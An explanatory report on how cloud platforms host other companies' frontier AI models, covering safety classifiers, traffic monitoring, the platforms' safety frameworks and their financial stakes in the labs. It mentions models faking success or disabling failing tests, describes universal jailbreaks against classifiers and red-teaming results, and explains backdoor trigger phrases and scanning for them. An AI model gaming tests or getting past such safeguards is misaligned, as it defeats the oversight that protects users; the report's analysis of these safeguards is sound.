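# How cloud platforms host other companies' frontier AI models: safety checks, conflicts of interest and responsibility

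## How a cloud platform sells another company's model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company that trains it is its developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI in the United States, or DeepSeek or Moonshot in China. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Getting answers from the model requires loading the weights onto specialised chips and running them, which is called inference. A business can use the model without dealing with the developer by going through a platform, a company that rents out computing power and also sells access to other companies' models from its own catalogue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all platforms. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells models through Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft sells them through Microsoft Foundry.

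In principle, the developer trains and tests the model and publishes claims about its safety, while the platform supplies machines, accounts, invoices and support. Safety measures complicate this division because only some are built into the model's weights. Others are separate software around the model, and which company operates that software varies by product. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is sold on AWS in two forms, each run by a different company.

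### Why developers sell through clouds

Microsoft argues that most corporate AI projects stall on "procurement, governance, networking, and data" rather than on the quality of the model. This is a sales pitch, but a plausible one. A company that already buys from Microsoft has a signed contract and a working login system. Anthropic tells such customers that their existing agreements with Azure, Microsoft's cloud, remove the need for separate vendor approvals. Spending on Claude also counts toward any amount the customer has already committed to spend on Azure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A customer with an unspent commitment can therefore buy Claude with money it already owes Microsoft.

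Data requirements also lead some buyers to Bedrock. Anthropic's own customer guide, *Claude Platform on AWS*, directs buyers there if they must meet US government security standards for cloud services or American health-privacy law, or if they want AWS to be the only company that processes their data.

Developers also need enormous computing capacity, which clouds have. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade. AWS, in turn, sells Claude to its business customers, and Amazon holds a large stake in Anthropic. Anthropic treats the clouds as a sales channel in its accounts, recording the full amount that customers pay through them as revenue and the clouds' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

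### Three hosting arrangements

AWS runs the models that other developers offer on Amazon Bedrock. It keeps a separate account for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates, and copies the developer's software into it. The developer cannot enter that account, so it has no access to Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* likewise tells customers that Anthropic personnel "have no access to the inference infrastructure". AWS decides who may use each Claude model and when new features arrive. It also sets each model's retirement date, which can differ from Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*. Google hosts and manages Claude in a similar way on Vertex AI. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who buy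 through any of these marketplaces accept that Anthropic is not responsible for the marketplace platform.

Anthropic still keeps some control by contract, though AWS has to carry out the terms. Anthropic can make human review of traffic a condition of access to a model, and Bedrock customers who want very large volumes need its approval as well as Amazon's.

Claude Platform on AWS reverses the roles. Anthropic runs the model, processes the prompts and sets the usage limits, while AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill. Amazon may still own much of the hardware, since Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure for the service, so the location of the machines doesn't reliably show who controls them. The same is true of Microsoft Foundry. Customers there can choose between Claude "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic operates the service in both cases, according to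 its technical guide, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The most capable models, Fable and Mythos, are available only in the version that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure.

The third arrangement is hosting an open-weight model, which the developer doesn't need to stay involved in. Anyone can download the model's weights, so a platform can host it, and so can a customer with enough hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an example. When AWS's automated filters flag traffic to OpenAI's other models on Bedrock, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts gpt-oss. Retention would achieve little for gpt-oss, because a user who wanted to avoid it could run the same model elsewhere.

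| | Platform runs the model (Claude on Amazon Bedrock) | Developer runs it, cloud bills for it (Claude Platform on AWS) | Platform or customer runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | AWS holds a working copy; Anthropic keeps the original | Anthropic, partly on AWS machines | Anyone who has downloaded them |
| Who runs the safety classifiers? | AWS, including those Anthropic supplies with the model | Anthropic | Whoever runs the model, if they choose to |
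| Who can read the logs? | AWS, under set conditions, and the customer | Anthropic and the customer; AWS sees billing and identity data | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can switch the model off? | AWS, sometimes at Anthropic's request | Anthropic; AWS could also block logins | Each host, for its own copy only |

InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, citing a US government export control directive. This illustrates the last row, because Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off access on Bedrock. If the models had been open-weight, no such request could have reached the copies that people had already downloaded.

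### The path of a prompt

Suppose a security engineer at a bank asks Fable 5 on Bedrock to find exploitable flaws in a piece of network software. The request is dual-use because the answer could help a defender repair the software or an attacker break in.

Before the prompt reaches the model, AWS checks that the bank's account may use that model. Fable 5 is open to all Bedrock customers, whereas Mythos 5 requires verification. The bank must have agreed to let AWS retain and review its traffic, or the request fails. The bank may also have added filters, which AWS sells under the name Guardrails. AWS describes them as configurable, so the customer decides how strict they are.

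The prompt next goes through safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a model's inputs and outputs and estimate whether they are harmful. Fable 5's classifiers block dual-use material in cybersecurity and biology. If one flags the engineer's prompt, the prompt doesn't reach the model, and Bedrock returns a refusal with the category of the restriction. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's technical page, warns customers that refusals are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and that their software should account for them.

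If the prompt passes, the model may still decline, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is the only safeguard built into the model's weights. If the model starts to answer, the classifiers keep checking the text and can stop the answer partway. The bank then pays for the text it has already received.

AWS and Anthropic give different accounts of what the engineer sees after a block. At launch, AWS told customers that harmful prompts would go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, for an answer. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, described the same automatic fallback in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. But in its guide to Bedrock's newer endpoint, Anthropic lists server-side fallback as unsupported and tells customers to build the switch into their own software. Foundry also lacks the feature, even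 though Anthropic runs the model there. The discrepancy is not dangerous, since a refusal reveals less than an answer from Opus 4.8, but it shows that a safeguard can work differently across sales channels even when the model is the same.

The last safeguards apply after the answer has been sent. AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and runs automated checks on it. AWS staff may then review what the classifiers flagged. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that slower checks can be more accurate than live ones because they do not have to keep up with a conversation. They can also detect patterns across many requests that each look innocent. If AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the bank what it is doing, and it can suspend the account.

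### Four kinds of safety claim

Developers' public statements about safety cover quite different things, and they do not all survive a change of host equally well.

Capability claims are about what a model can and cannot do. AWS's launch post for Fable 5 calls the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", and developers also publish findings that a model cannot do certain things, such as give real help with a weapon. These claims mostly still hold when another company hosts the same weights, except where they depend on tools or filters. For example, Anthropic's own service can let Claude run code and search the web on Anthropic's servers. Bedrock does not support those functions, so a score that depended on them may not hold there.

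Behaviour claims concern how the model tends to act. AWS (2026) told customers in its announcement of Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, that the model reports when it is stuck instead of claiming success, and that it is less likely to take shortcuts such as disabling a failing test. Training produces these habits, so they too should carry over, as long as the host serves the same weights and nobody retrains them. That last condition is harder to rely on with an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further, including to remove its habit of refusing.

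Claims about safeguards are more fragile because they depend on software that the host must install, keep running and update. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers" that Fable 5 carries, and only a small group of customers may use Mythos. The classifiers are therefore what makes Fable suitable for general sale and Mythos unsuitable. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists theft of the weights as a threat, since a thief would have the model without its outer protections.

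Companies test their safeguards by red-teaming, which means asking people to attack the system on purpose. The attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one works across a class of forbidden questions and is far more useful to someone with a long project. In a public challenge, Anthropic set red-teamers eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average.

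That is decent evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it comes from an earlier set of classifiers. Anthropic warned that the ones it deployed were smaller and might be less robust. Its policy at the time also required it to document how its models would meet the same standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. Anthropic did so internally and kept the findings confidential, so Bedrock customers could not see them. More recently, Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's rules for its most capable models apply on every cloud that offers them and that the real-time classifiers cover all traffic. This commitment is useful, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards perform on Bedrock.

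Claims about monitoring, or how a company catches misuse that gets past its other safeguards, depend most on the host. When Fable 5 launched, AWS explained that retaining data for 30 days would let Anthropic detect patterns of misuse. On Bedrock, AWS now keeps and reviews the data itself, and AWS's *Data retention* states that the developer does not receive customers' content. Misuse may still be detected, but that now depends on AWS.

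The change matters because other safety estimates depend on monitoring. In 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, partly because it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a new attack. When AWS runs the model, a fix may need both companies. AWS has to spot the attack in traffic that Anthropic cannot see, unless Anthropic learns of it another way, and AWS then has to deploy the new classifier. In April 2026 an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share anonymised classifier statistics with developers, which would help spot trends but would not show anyone the jailbreak itself. How fast the two companies can act together depends on their working relationship, which benchmarks of the model don't measure.

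Four questions therefore apply whenever a platform hosts a model whose safety is in doubt. What did the developer claim, and did the claim concern the model's weights or systems that someone else now runs? What did the platform itself check before or after it put the model on sale? What did the platform change, whether by delaying the model, adding filters, restricting customers or keeping more data? What happened as a result to the people using the model and to anyone it might have harmed?

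## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise about models they did not build

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all published rules, often called frontier safety frameworks, for handling AI models with dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks and describes the basic design they share. A company names capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models and promises stronger safeguards for any that reach a threshold.

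All three companies also train their own models, and they wrote these frameworks as developers. They have published much less about how they vet the models they sell but did not build.

### Whose models the frameworks cover

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon". It does not cover Claude, Llama or any other company's models on Bedrock.

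Amazon has fairly strict rules for its own models, with three capability thresholds. A model reaches the first if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the second if it would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them, and the third if it could fully replace human AI researchers. Amazon first tests the limits of what a model can do, then whether its safeguards hold. If a model reaches a threshold, the testers must tell senior executives, who decide whether to release it.

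Amazon has followed this procedure publicly at least once. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* describes benchmarks, expert red-teaming and experiments testing whether the model makes people better at dangerous tasks. Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. It also used outside evaluators, including METR for the AI research threshold, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

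Claude Mythos 5 shows how much the limit on scope matters. In AWS's post on the return of Fable 5, Amy Herzog wrote that the Mythos generation has powerful new cybersecurity capabilities, and that the most important objective for its guardrails is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. Her description comes close to Amazon's own definition of a dangerous cyber model. If Amazon had trained Mythos, its framework would probably have required safeguards, further testing and a decision by senior leadership before any public release. Because Anthropic trained it, the framework requires none of this, even though AWS sells the model.

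AWS's AI Red Team helped Anthropic improve Fable 5's protections before the model went back on sale. But the framework doesn't oblige AWS to do the same for the next outside model, so customers can't count on it.

Microsoft's rules reach slightly further. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised that February, "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning the development of models that Microsoft builds itself. The framework also covers an outside model if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Few companies fine-tune on that scale, and selling Grok or Claude unchanged doesn't meet the condition because it involves no fine-tuning.

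The framework also covers any model subject to frontier-model requirements under laws such as the EU AI Act. Microsoft could in theory read this to include other companies' models, but those requirements fall mainly on developers.

Microsoft screens the models that fall under the framework in two stages. It first runs benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, because it assumes a model must be strong in these before it can be very dangerous. It repeats these benchmarks at several points in training, before deployment and at least every six months. If a model does well enough, testers assess it more deeply by trying to draw out its full abilities, and rate it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft must bring any high or critical rating down to medium before release, or else pause.

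Even for its own models, Microsoft is still researching how to test for loss of control and harmful manipulation, and what level of risk to accept. It added both to its list of dangers in the 2026 revision.

Google's equivalent is the *Frontier Safety Framework* of Google DeepMind, the lab that trains its Gemini models. The framework sets capability levels at which the lab's own models need stronger security and safeguards. METR counts it as a developer's policy, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI. When Google sells Claude on Vertex AI, Anthropic's framework governs Claude's release.

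There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. The developer has the raw model, the training records and the staff who know it best, and it can run dangerous-capability tests before anyone else has access. If every cloud repeated those tests, much of the work would be duplicated. But the platform's safety then depends on the quality of the developer's framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, judged that these frameworks "have weak teeth" and found that those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. A second check by the platform would be most useful where the developer's own rules are weakest.

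### Microsoft's wider rulebook

Microsoft has a broader set of internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, which it rewrote over the past year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two chapters of the standard. The Developer Chapter applies to technology that Microsoft builds. The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application for its own staff or the public.

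A third-party model in the Foundry catalogue doesn't fit neatly into either category, because Microsoft didn't develop it and a bare model isn't an application. The Developer Chapter covers Foundry itself, which Microsoft built, and Microsoft applications that run on other companies' models. So if Microsoft puts an outside model into its Copilot assistant, a Microsoft team has to assess the risks of the finished product, but if a bank builds its own assistant on the same model through Foundry, the bank is largely responsible for that assessment.

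According to the report, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 reviews of especially sensitive uses, from July 2025 to June 2026. Its AI Red Team ran over 100 operations in 2025. These figures are good evidence that Microsoft has a working review system, but they don't separate out models from other developers, so readers can learn little from them about how Microsoft treats the catalogue.

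| Document | What it covers | Does it cover an unmodified outside model in the catalogue? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | Frontier models that Amazon develops | No |
| Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Microsoft's own frontier models, and outside models it fine-tunes heavily | No, on the natural reading |
| Microsoft's Developer Chapter | Models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds | Covers the platform around it |
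| Microsoft's Deployer Chapter | Other companies' applications that Microsoft deploys | No |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Google's own frontier models | No |

### Checks before a model goes on sale

Microsoft's account of its own image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, illustrates what a thorough check involves. The team filtered violent and abusive images out of the training data. It then tested MAI-Image-1 without outside safeguards, switched on filters for prompts and images, attacked the system again and added detectors where it found weaknesses. To protect children, it made the filters stricter and accepted that they would block some harmless images. For MAI-Image-2, people also manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images. Before the model went on Foundry, Microsoft tested it again and added more filters.

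Microsoft could do all this because it controlled the data, the raw model and the filters. A platform hosting another company's closed model can examine only what the developer lets it see. Open-weight models are easier to examine, though their developers usually keep the training data private.

The clearest routine check Microsoft describes for outside models is a security scan. In a March 2025 blog post, covered in VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, the company said it checks prominent models for malicious code, backdoors and tampering. A backdoor here is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular phrase. Microsoft's researchers have since found that part of the phrase can be enough to set it off, and they have built a scanner that looks for likely trigger phrases.

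These scans matter because a customer who loads a tampered model could let an attacker into its systems. But they cover only "high-visibility" models and check for a narrow set of problems, so a model can pass every scan and still explain how to make a nerve agent.

Google described similar checks in its 2025 documentation for Model Garden, the model catalogue on Vertex AI. It scans the files of featured partners' models to confirm that they are authentic. For open models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, Google relies on that site's malware scans and blocks any model those scans rate unsafe. Customers can still deploy models rated suspicious. Like Microsoft's scans, these check the software and do not test whether the model would help with something dangerous.

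Foundry also ranks models by safety. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would add a safety category to the leaderboard where it already compared models' quality, cost and speed. The category draws on public benchmarks. ToxiGen covers hate speech, HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

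A published ranking helps buyers who would otherwise see only the developer's own figures, but it has no pass mark, so a model can come last and stay on sale. WMDP is also an awkward measure of safety. Knowing a lot of biology is enough to give a model a bad score, so a very capable model with excellent safeguards could rank below a weak model with none.

The platforms rely more on filters. By default, Foundry blocks prompts and answers rated medium severity or above for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. This suits a customer-service chatbot but is less suited to a frontier model whose main danger is its skill at hacking, because a request to find a flaw in a server may contain nothing hateful or violent.

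Amazon's documents on Bedrock give less detail about checks before listing. Ahead of the first international AI safety summit, the British government asked companies how they test their models for dangerous capabilities. Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described tests of Titan, its own family of models at the time, although Bedrock already sold models from Anthropic, Meta and others. Two years later, Amazon also limited its Hiroshima report to its own Nova models. Both sets of questions were aimed at developers, so it was natural to answer this way, but Amazon did not use either opportunity to explain how it vets outside models.

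AWS's marketing can obscure the difference between a secure platform and a safe model. In a post about securing AI systems, AWS tells customers that on its cloud "model choice is decoupled from security infrastructure". Customers get the same security controls whichever model they pick, which is a real advantage for a bank worried about leaks. These controls have no bearing on whether one model is more dangerous than another, but a reader could easily take the statement as reassurance about the models themselves.

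AWS and Microsoft have sometimes gone beyond their published routines. AWS did so with Fable 5, and Microsoft ran its own safety tests on xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Neither company has tied such work to a published standard that an outside model must meet before it goes on sale.

### Terms of use and removal

The contract terms are more precise and put much of the responsibility on the customer. Microsoft's model-specific terms for Foundry require anyone who uses Grok to follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and give xAI the right to enforce it. Customers must not use Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 models for weapons, espionage or other activities that risk death or injury.

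The terms for Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, go furthest. The customer must filter the output for unlawful content or have it reviewed before distribution, and must monitor its own users for abuse. It also gives up any legal claim against Black Forest Labs over a failure to filter properly. A small company that adds one of these models to its app therefore takes on moderation work it may not be equipped to do.

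Some terms could discourage customers from checking a model themselves. The Mistral terms prohibit "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of Mistral's models. The clause is probably meant to stop attacks on the service, but on a broad reading it could cover a customer who tries to jailbreak a model before offering it to the public. If customers may not test a model and the platform doesn't publish its own tests, they have only the developer's safety evidence to rely on.

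The rules for cutting off a customer are fairly clear. In 2023 Amazon said it might suspend a Bedrock customer who kept breaking its policies or those of the model's developer. It would consider how serious and frequent the violations were, and whether the customer cooperated and had any means of preventing misuse.

The rules for removing a model are much less clear. Microsoft promises to pause a model whose risks it cannot reduce, and Amazon promises to hold one back until its safeguards work, but both promises apply to the companies' own models. None of the documents here sets out what would make a platform withdraw another company's model on safety grounds. They also leave open whether a successful universal jailbreak would be enough, how long the developer would have to fix it, and who at the platform would decide. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 doesn't help answer these questions,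 because Anthropic requested it and cited a government directive.

A platform's promises can also change when it takes on a new model. In its November 2025 Hiroshima report, Amazon stated that Bedrock "does not store or review customer prompts". By June 2026, Fable 5 customers had to accept both storage and review of their prompts. This requirement probably made Fable 5 safer to sell, but it also means customers can't assume that a general statement about Bedrock is true of every model on it.

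### Amazon's statements in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amazon made a public statement that, taken literally, goes well beyond its framework. Days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down. According to the Chinese news report *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed him, while those of Nvidia and Meta said companies should assess and control the risks themselves.

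Amazon took a position in between. A spokesperson said models should be released when they are "ready and safe", after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards. The spokesperson added that there are risks "if that doesn't happen collectively". But Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) noted that Amazon did not call for a slowdown.

The statement makes no exception for models that other companies build. If Amazon means it to cover them, the principle should apply to Bedrock, where Amazon decides which models to sell. Amazon would then have to form its own view of whether an outside model is ready, or at least explain why it trusts the developer's view. The spokesperson did not say who should judge a model's readiness or by what test. Until Amazon does, the statement is better read as a position in a public debate than as a rule for its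 catalogue.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, returned to the subject on 24 November. In *Get the foundation right*, Moore (2026) reported his view that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and that companies should be bold in deploying AI. His view has some merit, because an emergency brake works only if someone notices the danger in time, and switching off a model that thousands of businesses depend on also does damage. AWS customers had seen such damage in June, when they lost access to Fable 5.

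A platform needs some way to stop a model when the checks before it goes on sale miss something. If that method is unreliable, the earlier checks matter more, and AWS has published least about those. It is easier to advise customers to be bold when they can see what their supplier has tested.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the Bing trial in India

Microsoft once had a more formal way of reviewing another company's models. In 2021 it set up review processes with OpenAI under a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft was helping to fund OpenAI's models and planned to use them. Staff from both companies gave the board detailed records of how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks, including through adversarial testing. The review also looked for capabilities the model might have. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the board had by then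 reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

On paper, this arrangement was stronger than anything in today's frameworks because the platform took part in the safety review of another company's model before release. Yet Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without waiting for the board.

In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and Kokotajlo had heard that the board had not approved the test. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

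Microsoft later reversed itself, and Shaw confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them afterwards. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported that OpenAI's directors had found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the trials.

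The trial involved a small number of users, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone. It matters because Microsoft had agreed to a review before deployment, and part of the company then gave users the model without one. The public learned of this about a year and a half later, from someone who had left OpenAI. Microsoft's first answer was also wrong, which suggests that its press office, at least, had no reliable record of which models the board had reviewed.

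A similar question could arise under Microsoft's current framework. The company promises to assess its own frontier models "prior to deployment", but it doesn't define deployment. It also lists releasing a model to small groups of trusted users as a safety measure. A small trial on unsuspecting search users is different, but a product team in a hurry might describe it as a trusted-user release. Defining deployment to include any exposure to the public would prevent this.

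It is unclear whether the board still reviews models. Microsoft's 2026 framework doesn't mention the board and leaves the final decision on Microsoft's own models to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme.

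## The platforms' financial stakes in the labs they host

When Microsoft joined the Deployment Safety Board, it was also OpenAI's main investor and only cloud supplier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now each own part of at least one leading lab, rent it computing power, sell its models and build competing ones. Anthropic told investors that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A platform that finds a fault in one of these labs' models therefore has money at stake in how it responds.

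### Investments and spending commitments

The best evidence on Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. American companies must file this document before they sell shares to the public, and they can be sued if it misleads investors. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so figures for it come mostly from announcements by the companies involved.

Amazon's quarterly report lists its investments, and *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares that report with Anthropic's filing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of Google's funding, and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists Microsoft's investment. Anthropic raised its minimum commitment to Google in an amended filing on 2 November, so the spending figures come from that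 version, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026: $8 billion in convertible notes (2023–2025) and $10 billion in preferred shares (second quarter of 2026). Up to $15 billion more is available | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | About $10 billion in preferred shares, agreed in March 2026, on top of earlier investments. Up to $20 billion more is available until December 2030 |
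| Invested in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026, with $15 billion paid first and the rest subject to conditions | About $13 billion committed since 2019; a stake of roughly 27% in October 2025 | None announced |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on its cloud | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
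| OpenAI's spending commitment to its cloud | $138 billion: $38 billion agreed in November 2025 and $100 billion added in February 2026 | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | OpenAI buys capacity, but the companies have not announced a total |
| Its own competing models | Nova | MAI | Gemini |

Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. The preferred shares carry no ordinary vote.

Anthropic's commitments to the three clouds total $276.2 billion, about 31% of all the computing and infrastructure it has signed up for. OpenAI's commitments are larger but harder to assess. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $248 billion in contracts between Amazon and the two labs, consistent with the table. It found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so OpenAI may be able to cancel some of its commitments.

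Some of this money returns to the platforms that invested it. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic can then use the money to help pay its bills from Amazon. Google's further funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Google can delay it if Anthropic misses its targets.

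### Two disputed facts

Anthropic owes the spending commitment of more than $100 billion in its deal with AWS, although press accounts have disagreed about which company does. Anthropic's filing names Amazon as the supplier and puts the minimum at $110 billion. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference, subject to certain adjustments. Amazon's investments in Anthropic are separate agreements.

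Accounts also differ on whether Amazon has a seat on Anthropic's board. Amazon said in 2024, during a British inquiry into its investment, that it had none, and nothing in Anthropic's voting structure suggests that it has gained one since. Amazon's shares give it no vote in electing directors. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders controls 50.1% of the votes for the other directors. A contract could in principle still give an investor the right to nominate a director.

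Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after the board fired and rehired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024.

Amazon and Google have large economic interests in Anthropic. Anthropic projected that after its share sale Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%. Their agreements cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps offer little protection.

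The lack of votes also affects what investors can easily find out. Companies normally list their dealings with major shareholders in a special section of the prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic defines those shareholders by their voting shares, so its largest suppliers and investors don't appear there. It also found that neither Microsoft nor Google's parent, Alphabet, named Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Alphabet referred to "a private company". A bank choosing a model on Vertex AI therefore couldn't learn from Alphabet's filings that Google owns a large part of Claude's developer.

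### How OpenAI's exclusive tie to Microsoft loosened

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's Azure. No other major cloud platform could sell them, so a company that wanted GPT-4 had to buy it from OpenAI or Microsoft.

OpenAI soon needed more computing power than Microsoft was willing or able to build. In January 2025 the two companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and the investor SoftBank. OpenAI's programming interface, or API, which lets other companies build on its models, remained exclusive to Azure, so the change didn't affect who could sell the models.

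The first OpenAI models on Bedrock were the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because they were open-weight, Amazon didn't need an exception from Microsoft.

OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, then worth about $135 billion, and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. A week later OpenAI signed its first large contract with AWS, but only to rent machines.

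Amazon's investment followed in February 2026. In April Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI's closed models then reached Bedrock by mid-year. Microsoft remained a major shareholder and kept a share of OpenAI's revenue, so it can still profit when a customer buys access to OpenAI's models through Amazon.

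Now that Microsoft is no longer the only reseller of OpenAI's models, a second platform can test the same model and may notice something the first missed. But each platform also has more reason to release models quickly. Microsoft could previously delay an OpenAI model without losing the sale to another cloud, but now its customers can go to AWS.

### How Claude came to Foundry

Until late 2025, large companies could buy Claude through Amazon or Google but not through Microsoft's catalogue. But Microsoft was already a customer itself. In September 2025 it began offering Claude in parts of its Copilot assistant, although the model ran outside Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft evidently thought Claude was good enough to put in a major product alongside OpenAI's models.

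Two months later, Microsoft, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a deal in which Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, a commitment that has since grown to the $44.9 billion in its filing. Claude went on sale in Foundry at the same time.

The companies announced the investment, the cloud contract and the catalogue listing as one package. This made commercial sense, since Anthropic needed computing power and Microsoft wanted a second leading lab. But Microsoft therefore already had billions of dollars at stake in the wider relationship when it assessed any particular version of Claude. It may well have reviewed the model's safety carefully, but it would have been awkward for Microsoft to conclude that Claude should not be listed.

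### What each financial tie encourages

The cloud platforms keep a fee on each sale of Claude through their marketplaces. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44%, or roughly $14.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. If the platforms kept a fifth of that $14.6 billion, which is only a guess, they earned nearly $3 billion between them.

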